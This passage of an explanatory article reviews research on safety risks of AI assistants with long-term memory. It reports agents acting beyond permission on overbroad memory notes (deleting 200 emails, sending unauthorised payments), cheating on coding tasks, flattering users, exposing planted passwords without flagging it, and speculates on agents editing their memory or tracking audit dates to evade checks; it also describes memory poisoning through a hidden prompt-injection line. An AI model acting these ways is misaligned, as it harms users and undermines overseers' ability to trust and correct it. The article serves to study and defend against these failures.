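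DeChant acknowledges that many of these risks had not yet appeared in deployed models when he wrote. He also notes that the risks and benefits overlap, because the same record that lets an inspector check an agent can compromise the privacy of everyone who lives with it.

### What a test with an empty memory misses

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe the testing problem with a simple formula. A system's output $y$ depends on the input $x$ and on its internal state $z_t$, which includes everything it carries over from earlier use:

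$$y \sim p(\cdot \mid z_t, x)$$

The results of a release test on a frozen system still apply six months later because the system's state never changes. If the system has memory, the release test covers only its initial state $z_0$. Tomás's and Ana's assistants both start from $z_0$, but their states diverge further with every conversation.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter. In one experiment, Claude models did small coding chores such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model wrote a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task that required the model to ask the user or run a check before acting. Other experiments used notes from different harmless conversations.

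| Model | What led to the note | Later behaviour | No memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | User waived confirmation | Unsafe action in everyday tasks | Under 1% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | User waived confirmation | Unsafe action in everyday tasks | Under 1% | 58% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | User asked for kindness | Preferred the user's weaker poem | 21% | 55% |
| Opus 4.7 | User complained of uncritical feedback | Found flaws in sound arguments | About 1% | 60% |
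| Opus 4.8 | Agent repaired outdated software tests | Cheated on coding tasks | 29% | 74% |

These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks where the memory shouldn't apply and loaded the relevant notes automatically. A real assistant might not retrieve those notes. Some models were also less susceptible to some of the effects. Claude Fable 5, for example, cheated barely more often with notes than without.

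Still, the results are strong evidence that a model that scores well with an empty memory may not score well once its memory is in use. Testing with an empty memory can even rank two models in the wrong order. In one test, agents had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions that included one harmful item. Without memory, Sonnet 5 acted unsafely 33% of the time, while Sonnet 4.6 rarely did. With notes, Sonnet 5 acted unsafely 63% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 about 83%.

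Developers publish safety test results in system cards, such as Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, an outside summary, reports that Anthropic ran about a dozen alignment assessments in 24 hours before making the model available in internal tools, and that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use. This example isn't about memory, but it shows that even careful testing before use can miss what happens afterwards. System cards would be easier to interpret if they stated what the model had in memory during each test.

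Liang and colleagues, working as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and Pulipaka and colleagues have both published tests with memory turned on. PersistBench, by Pulipaka and colleagues, puts stored facts into the model's instructions. Both groups used fairly small memories, so their tests couldn't show how behaviour changes over months.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant as its memory grew. They simulated about 4,000 interactions with an office assistant at a medical practice. After every 200 interactions, they asked it the same 40 questions, without letting it save anything from the test. They also asked each question without memory. They counted a failure as memory-induced only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved record. In one type of failure,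 the assistant answered a diabetic patient with details from another diabetic patient's file.

The failure rate usually rose as memory grew. It reached roughly 30 to 50% on this stream and a similar one from a university office when the memory design searched widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20% when memory was limited to recent exchanges. These percentages are higher than the everyday risk because each question had already caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot. Failure rates on random questions were lower but also rose as memory grew.

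### Three remedies and their costs

Testing each assistant after every change to its memory would solve the problem, but it isn't feasible for a product with many users. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three alternatives.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test with synthetic memories before release | Creating long histories and running each test with many of them | Histories nobody thought to create, and chains of events that develop over months |
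| Repeat the tests during use | Many test runs, and access to private memories | Rare problems, and changes between tests |
| Test with an empty memory and assume the results generalise | Almost nothing extra | Any change that memory causes |

*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents over several rounds using synthetic memory that mixes harmless and misleading entries. The choice of harmless entries also affects the results. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adding ordinary interactions to another benchmark, MemoryDojo, changed how often planted memories affected later tasks.

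A chain of cause and effect is harder to imitate in synthetic memories. Tomás's assistant might misread a remark in March, act on it in April, and treat his silence as approval in May. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that the upward trend persisted for most designs when they shuffled the order of interactions, which is encouraging for synthetic memories. However, they replayed a fixed series of interactions, so the assistant's actions couldn't change what users asked next.

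Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which simulated users interact with the agent over many sessions. Testers would periodically pause the agent's learning and measure its behaviour. They could then use these histories to train a second system to forecast how a real assistant's behaviour will change. Both the testing and the forecasting could fail if small differences grow over time. A difference that doubles every ten sessions is about a thousand times larger after a hundred. The sandbox might also never produce the rare history that leads to harmful behaviour, so good runs can't rule out the problem, even though a single bad run would prove it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue by analogy with physical systems such as the weather, so it is unclear how serious these obstacles are for assistants.

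Repeated tests during use avoid the need to imitate real histories, but a provider can test only a sample. Suppose a share $f$ of users have memories that make their assistant unsafe, and the provider tests $n$ memories at random. If the test always detects an unsafe memory, the chance of missing them all is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If one memory in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no unsafe memories. The provider would have to sample about 3,000 memories for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing each of them with 1,000 questions would take three million runs per round, and the provider would be reading the private memories of people who may not have agreed to it.

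These tests also need a version of the assistant without memory for comparison. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents on an Enron employee's emails from the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated for agents both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive. A provider that only counted incidents over time could blame memory for incidents caused by a change in what users send. DeChant also warned that an assistant that remembers the tests may learn to recognise them.

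The third remedy, trusting that results generalise, takes the least work but already looks doubtful for some models. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that it will be enough when memory consists of text and has a limited effect on a model's behaviour. Developers can help by limiting how much memory builds up. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest stopping a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where people can predict its behaviour, and pausing or undoing what it has learned when predictions fail. This would leave testers with fewer states to cover, though users would lose some of the benefit of memory.

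### Legible and opaque memory

Memory is easier to test and monitor when it is stored as text. A provider can search the notes of Tomás's assistant for phrases such as "don't ask", compare this month's notes with last month's, and delete them if something goes wrong. If there are too many notes for people to read, the provider can have another model read them. It can also filter only what the assistant retained rather than everything it saw.

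Comparing versions of a memory requires keeping the old ones. Hyrax's company blog post *Claude Unified Memory Changes What Your Agents Actually Know* (2026) reports that Anthropic merged the memories of Claude's chat and Cowork products in August 2026 into a store that updates continuously. The post warns engineering teams that this store is outside version control, the software they use to track every change to their files. A memory can therefore be readable text and still leave a poor record of its changes.

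Software can also check text memories when a model retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a question with those in each retrieved record before the model answers. If a nurse asks about one patient and the search returns another patient's file, the monitor can remove that record or have the model answer without memory. It caught 97% of memory-induced failures in the medical test and 98% in the university test, but its reported scores imply that only about 54% of its warnings were correct in the medical test and 40% in the university test.

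Nobody can search saved vectors for Ana's name, although some vectors are easier to interpret because they correspond to a known piece of text. Changes to the weights are even harder to search or interpret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that if an assistant retrieves harmful information from a document, its provider can delete the document. After six months of weight updates, people are using a different model from the one the developer tested.

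Opaque memory could also hide reasoning. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute before it produces a token. For longer reasoning, it usually writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which overseers can read. If it could instead save intermediate results as vectors and read them back, it could reason for any number of steps without producing text for overseers to read. Current text notes don't allow this, so the concern applies to possible future designs.

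Even with text, overseers may not know how a note will affect behaviour. Tallam expresses this with a score for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here $\mu$ is how quickly the part changes, $c$ how strongly it affects behaviour, $r$ how easily people can reverse a change, and $o$ how easily they can observe one. Each runs from 0 to 1. Tallam's values give scores of 0.02 for an agent's written description of itself, 0.61 for its memory and 0.90 for its weights. The values are his own rough judgments, so the scores aren't measurements. Raising $o$ for memory from his value of 0.55 to the maximum of 1 lowers its score only to 0.35, because memory still changes quickly and those changes are still hard to reverse.

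### Are readable notes faithful and complete?

A clear note can still misrepresent what the user wanted. Liang and colleagues had 599 notes about permission rated on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. The note was broader than the user's instruction in 93% of cases, by about two levels on average. In another test, the user told the agent to "prioritize speed here", and only 32 of 575 notes linked this instruction to the task at hand.

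They describe the error in terms of scope. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the lesson of the original conversation $H$ applies, and $\text{sc}(m)$ the situations the note $m$ covers. The note is too broad if

$$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

which means that it covers at least one situation the conversation doesn't. Suppose Tomás waives confirmation for deleting old shopping lists, and such deletions make up 10% of the assistant's later tasks. If the note says only "Doesn't want to confirm actions", it also covers the other 90%, including payments. Somebody who reads the note without the conversation has no way to notice the mistake.

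A narrower note doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because an agent can still apply it too broadly. Liang and colleagues found that the notes' ratings didn't consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely. They conclude that reading notes is not enough, and their evidence supports this. An auditor also has to compare the notes with the conversations they came from and test what the agent does.

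*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows a similar tendency in other models. After a passing remark in a chat about something else, five models wrote notes mentioning anxiety, numbers or forms in 78 to 100% of cases, versus 0 to 5% without the remark. These notes affected later answers much less consistently, and only DeepSeek clearly omitted important information more often than it did with notes from the same chat without the remark.

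Notes may also leave things out. Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted fake passwords in the files of coding agents and checked whether the agents exposed them. They searched the agents' replies, the files the agents wrote and a separate log of their tool calls, because an agent can keep a password out of its reply and still write it to a file. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour, so an overseer who relied on the agents' own accounts would have missed all of it. This is a good reason to have separate software record what an agent does.

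### Who may change the record?

DeChant proposes four principles for safe episodic memory. People should be able to read the memories. Users should be able to add and delete them. The memories should be separate from the rest of the system, so that people can detach them. The agent should not be able to edit them.

The principle of readable memory allows people to read memories indirectly, through summaries or answers to questions like "what was different this time?". DeChant expects this to be necessary because raw records, especially video, would take up too much space. But a summary can be as misleading as an agent's notes, so somebody has to check a sample of the summaries against the original records.

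Letting users add and delete memories protects their privacy and gives them some control over the agent. For example, they could add a record of a past mistake as a warning. But this control can conflict with oversight. If a company can delete the evidence that it misused an agent, an inspector learns very little from reading the agent's memories.

Detachable memory is probably the most useful of the four for testing, because it lets researchers run the same model with and without its memories. They can already do this with memories kept in text stores, but not with memories spread through the weights.

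The rule that an agent should not edit its own memory is the hardest to reconcile with current products. DeChant argues that an agent rewarded for the performance it reports from memory could raise its reward by changing the memory instead of doing better work. But MemGPT and many coding agents let the model edit its own notes. *Is this machine playing? (2026)* gives an agent separate text files for episodic and semantic memory, and tells it that the memory may need fixing if a problem keeps coming back. People can also read and correct these files, so the design follows the principle of readable memory but breaks the rule against editing by the agent.

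A strict ban would also make assistants less useful, since Tomás would have to correct every outdated note by hand.

An append-only log, to which software can add entries but never change old ones, offers a compromise. The agent can still revise its notes, while separate software records every event and every version of each note:

- 3 May: Tomás writes "no need to ask" while the assistant is deleting old shopping lists.
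- 3 May: The assistant saves "Doesn't want to confirm deletions of old lists."
- 9 June: The assistant changes this to "Doesn't want to confirm actions."

If the assistant pays a false invoice in July, an overseer can see when the note became too broad and restore the earlier version. Some systems already come close to this. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and can replace its outdated notes, while the system keeps a complete record of what the agent did. But those notes last only for one task and session, and Ding and colleagues call rollback, which restores an earlier state, the rarest capability.

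Even with the log, a bad note can guide the assistant before anybody reads it. Having the assistant act on the raw log instead is still dangerous. In Liang and colleagues' tests, raw transcripts of the harmless chores raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This was usually lower than the rate with notes but far higher than the rate without memory. A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with a user's wish to delete something.

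The assistant doesn't need access to the whole log, so its operator could let only inspectors read the entries about past safety audits. That would make it harder for the assistant to learn when the next audit is due, but only if it hasn't already written the dates in its own notes.

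## What happens when a memory is false, unauthorised or due for deletion?

Suppose Tomás's assistant visits a bakery's website, and the page contains a hidden line telling AI assistants that their user always buys from this bakery. A model may treat text it reads as if it came from the user, a weakness known as prompt injection. Without long-term memory, the line can spoil only one order, because it disappears with the context window. But if the assistant saves "Tomás prefers this bakery", the line can affect every later session that retrieves the note. Researchers call this memory poisoning. Du points out that an agent's notes shape its decisions, which shape its next notes, so one bad entry can affect many later ones.

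### How often false text takes hold

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers added one misleading text to something the agent read in its first task, then had it carry on with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows results for 93 series of tasks, with a text that the researchers had not tuned to any memory system.

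| Memory system | Series where it stored some of the text | Later tasks where it retrieved the text | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | Series where the agent acted on it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

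Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time, so the differences between systems arise mostly after storage. Graphiti saves the whole text, but its search returns short facts that often omit it. Letta's last two figures are nearly equal, which suggests that once the text began to affect Letta, it affected most of the later tasks. Letta keeps part of its memory in the context window in every session, which would explain this.

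When Yang and colleagues had another model tune the text to each system, the rates in the last column rose to between 30% and 71%. In a separate test with mixed tasks, where the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, they ranged from 0% to 45%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also found, with older models, that false records were harder to plant in a memory that already held correct, relevant ones. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk for someone who has used an assistant for years.

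Deleting the original note may not remove every copy of its text. In 18 to 40% of the later tasks where a system retrieved the untuned text, at least one retrieved copy came from a note written after the first session.

Commercial assistants can store false memories too. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a version of ChatGPT each did so in 24 of 25 attempts. In tests of several models, the whole attack changed the model's answers in 41 to 74% of cases and its actions in 3 to 66% when the later request was closely related to the false memory. When the request was only distantly related, neither figure was above 5%. The bakery note would matter when Tomás wants a cake, but hardly at all when he asks about his tax return.

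### When a note grants permission

A false permission can do more damage than a false preference, and it can arise without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when software condensed its context, and it then deleted more than 200 messages that she had only asked it to review.

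Suppose Tomás writes to his assistant at work, "You may email the client this once." The assistant sends the email and saves the note "May email clients," which omits that the permission covered only one client and one email. A month later, the assistant finds an unpaid invoice from a different client and sends a demand for payment without asking. Anyone who reads only the note would think the assistant had permission.

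Cerruti and colleagues separate the error in the note from the action that follows. For a requested action $a$, let $A(S,a)$ be 1 if the true state of permissions $S$ allows it and 0 if not, and let $A_M(M,a)$ be the same for the stored memory $M$. The memory contains a false permission if

$$A(S,a) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad A_M(M,a) = 1$$

In the example, Tomás's permission ran out with the first email, so $A = 0$ for the demand, but the note makes $A_M = 1$. If $F$ is the event that the memory falsely permits an unauthorised request and $G$ the event that the agent carries it out, then the share of unauthorised requests that go wrong in this way is

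$$P(F)\times P(G \mid F)$$

The experiment measured both parts using two models. One model, the writer, kept notes on permissions as workplace messages arrived. The other, the executor, received a request and could consult only those notes. Requests came in pairs that differed in one detail, such as the amount of money, so that one was allowed and the other wasn't. A program checked each action against a hidden record of the true permissions.

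The seven writers did worst when they updated structured records one batch of messages at a time. Their notes then falsely permitted 25.9% of unauthorised requests in purchasing, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance. The executors acted on a false permission in 99.0% of 390 trials. They took the same actions in only one of 390 trials after the researchers corrected the notes, which shows that the faulty notes caused the actions.

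The 99.0% partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers chose executors that followed correct notes without error and gave them no other record to consult. An assistant that could look up Tomás's original message might do better, though it could still make mistakes. In a side test, executors that read all the messages instead of notes still carried out 34% of unauthorised requests in cybersecurity and 13% in finance.

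Repeated updating caused most of the harm, as with the puzzle notes that models kept rewriting. When models read the whole history and wrote structured notes in one pass, the notes led to unauthorised actions in about 1% of cases, compared with 28% when models updated them in batches.

In purchasing and finance, most errors began when a source without authority repeated an old or different permission. In one case, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limited this to lunches. A purchasing system later listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments", the writer copied that into its notes, and the executor ordered the refreshments. In cybersecurity, the usual error was that the writer failed to save a valid update, which left a cancelled permission in force.

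Turning "this once" into a standing permission is slightly different from both errors. It is closer to the mistakes in *The Memory Trap*, where agents' notes about permission were usually broader than the user's instruction.

Agents also treated their own logs as permission. In one test, an executor referred an unauthorised $5,700 coffee order to a person instead of placing it. The writer then read the log entry about the referral and created a permission for exactly that order. Across the experiment, writers created 171 permissions based only on the agent's own log, compared with four when the log lines had no content.

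### Safeguards and the actions they block

Cerruti and colleagues tested two main safeguards. One was a source check, which kept a stored permission only if every message it cited was real and came from someone entitled to grant permission. The other was a permanent change log. The writer recorded only what had changed, and ordinary software added each change to the log and worked out the current permissions from it. The table shows the percentage of unauthorised and legitimate requests that the executors carried out.

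| | Unauthorised: no safeguard | Unauthorised: source check | Unauthorised: change log | Legitimate: no safeguard | Legitimate: source check | Legitimate: change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 26.7 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 96.2 | 12.8 | 92.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 77.5 |
| Finance | 45.8 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 98.8 | 28.0 | 24.4 |
| All requests | 23.5 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 93.1 | 53.2 | 68.6 |

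The source check made the purchasing agent nearly useless because it deleted a valid permission whenever the writer had also cited a colleague's message about it. The change log worked well in purchasing, but in finance the writers missed many genuine permissions. Neither safeguard helped in cybersecurity, where the outdated permissions had come from the right person.

The source check wouldn't catch "May email clients" either, because Tomás did write the message that the note cites. The check doesn't cover whether the message supports the note's wording or whether the permission still applies. *TRACE* (2026) gives a similar example of a booking confirmation, which stays genuine after somebody cancels the booking. A change log could handle the email correctly, but only if the assistant recorded the limit ("one email, to this client") and then recorded that the email had used it up. The check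 also has to happen at the right time. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies actions that agents commit using permissions that were valid earlier in the task but have since lapsed.

Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every three batches worked better overall. It cut unauthorised actions from an average of 27.7% to 4.3% and slightly increased legitimate ones, though the writer had to read up to three times as much text. The results depended on timing. In one purchasing test, unauthorised actions were at 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Telling the writer to record only permissions from an authorised approver also helped in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it nearly doubled unauthorised actions, from 10.5% to 20.4%, because more updates failed to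 save.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) got much better results from source labels. They gave models pairs of histories containing the same claim, once from the user and once from another source, such as a tool or the assistant itself. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and note-writing method, some notes lost this difference. On average, the notes kept 26% of the claims that lacked the user's authority, and made about two-thirds of those look more authoritative than they were. When software labelled each note with its source, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

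The two studies don't really conflict. Zhan and colleagues based each label on the main message behind a note, while the source check rejected a record if any message it cited came from the wrong person. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test permissions that changed over time, which caused many of the failures in the other study. Source labels look like an easy first step, but they can't replace a record of when a permission ends.

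### Asking an assistant to forget

Suppose Ana doesn't want anyone to keep information about her health, and Tomás tells his assistant, "Please forget that Ana is allergic to nuts." A simple system with embedding search stores this message like any other, and because the message mentions the allergy, the assistant now has two records of it.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested 135 requests of this kind in long synthetic conversations. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact, even in answer to indirect or manipulative questions, while still remembering unrelated facts and learning similar new ones. The best result was two passes out of 135, and most systems had none. This is a very strict standard, since a system with an independent 80% chance on each of 11 questions would pass only about 9% of the time. The separate scores tell us more. These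 are percentages for systems running on GPT-5.6 Luna:

| System | Forgot when asked directly | Withheld the fact under probing | Kept unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 37.9 | 25.6 | 20.0 |
| A-MEM | 33.0 | 24.7 | 59.3 |
| Whole conversation in context | 26.8 | 27.6 | 73.3 |
| LightMem | 17.9 | 18.0 | 88.0 |
| SimpleMem | 16.1 | 18.7 | 82.7 |
| Embedding search | 14.7 | 12.9 | 67.3 |
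| Mem0 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 80.0 |

LangMem forgot the most, but it also deleted information nobody had asked it to delete, including a user's street address. When Mem0 failed to forget a fact, it usually repeated it word for word. An assistant's assurance that it has forgotten something is weak evidence, because *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that models say they have forgotten information they can still produce.

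These tests used requests in conversation, so they don't show how well a delete button works in a commercial product. Removing a chosen entry is simpler than working out what "forget that" refers to.

### What a deleted record leaves behind

Even if Tomás deletes the right entry, other records may still contain the information. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) lists summaries, embeddings and caches among the places where copies can survive, and proposes measuring what remains in each kind of storage separately. Ding and colleagues say that forgetting in current agents mostly changes what the agent retrieves rather than erasing the information.

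An assistant can also infer some deleted facts from the notes that remain. Suppose Tomás deletes the note "Ana is pregnant", but other notes record that she has given up wine and wants advice on cots. The assistant can easily conclude from these that she is pregnant. To prevent this, it would have to delete notes that Tomás may want to keep.

Ohrimenko therefore tracks which messages depend on which others, so that software can find the later messages it also has to remove. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) uses encryption for the same purpose. The software computes the key for each summary from the keys of the messages behind it, so destroying one message's key makes everything derived from that message unreadable. In the paper's test, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered all 35 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion, 22 when each item had an independent key, and none when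 the keys were linked.

This thoroughness has a high price. Deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 74.8% of the derived memories. If a summary draws on $k$ messages and a user deletes a random share $p$ of all messages, the chance of losing the summary is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 137$, this is about 75%. Software could write new summaries from the remaining messages, but it would have to process those messages again. Shorter summaries of single topics would also limit the loss, because each would depend on fewer messages.

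### Removing a fact from weights

If a provider has trained a model on Tomás's chats, deleting his notes doesn't change the weights. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model's weights. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without that data, which is far too expensive for every deletion request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, but a fact that seems to be gone may still appear when someone asks a different question.

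Written stores have similar problems with summaries and inferences, but software can at least record which message each note came from. Xie and colleagues also describe in-context unlearning, where a prompt makes a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. This hides the information without removing it, because the weights don't change. If the provider instead deleted Tomás's personal LoRA module, that would remove the information about Ana's allergy along with everything else the module had learned about him.
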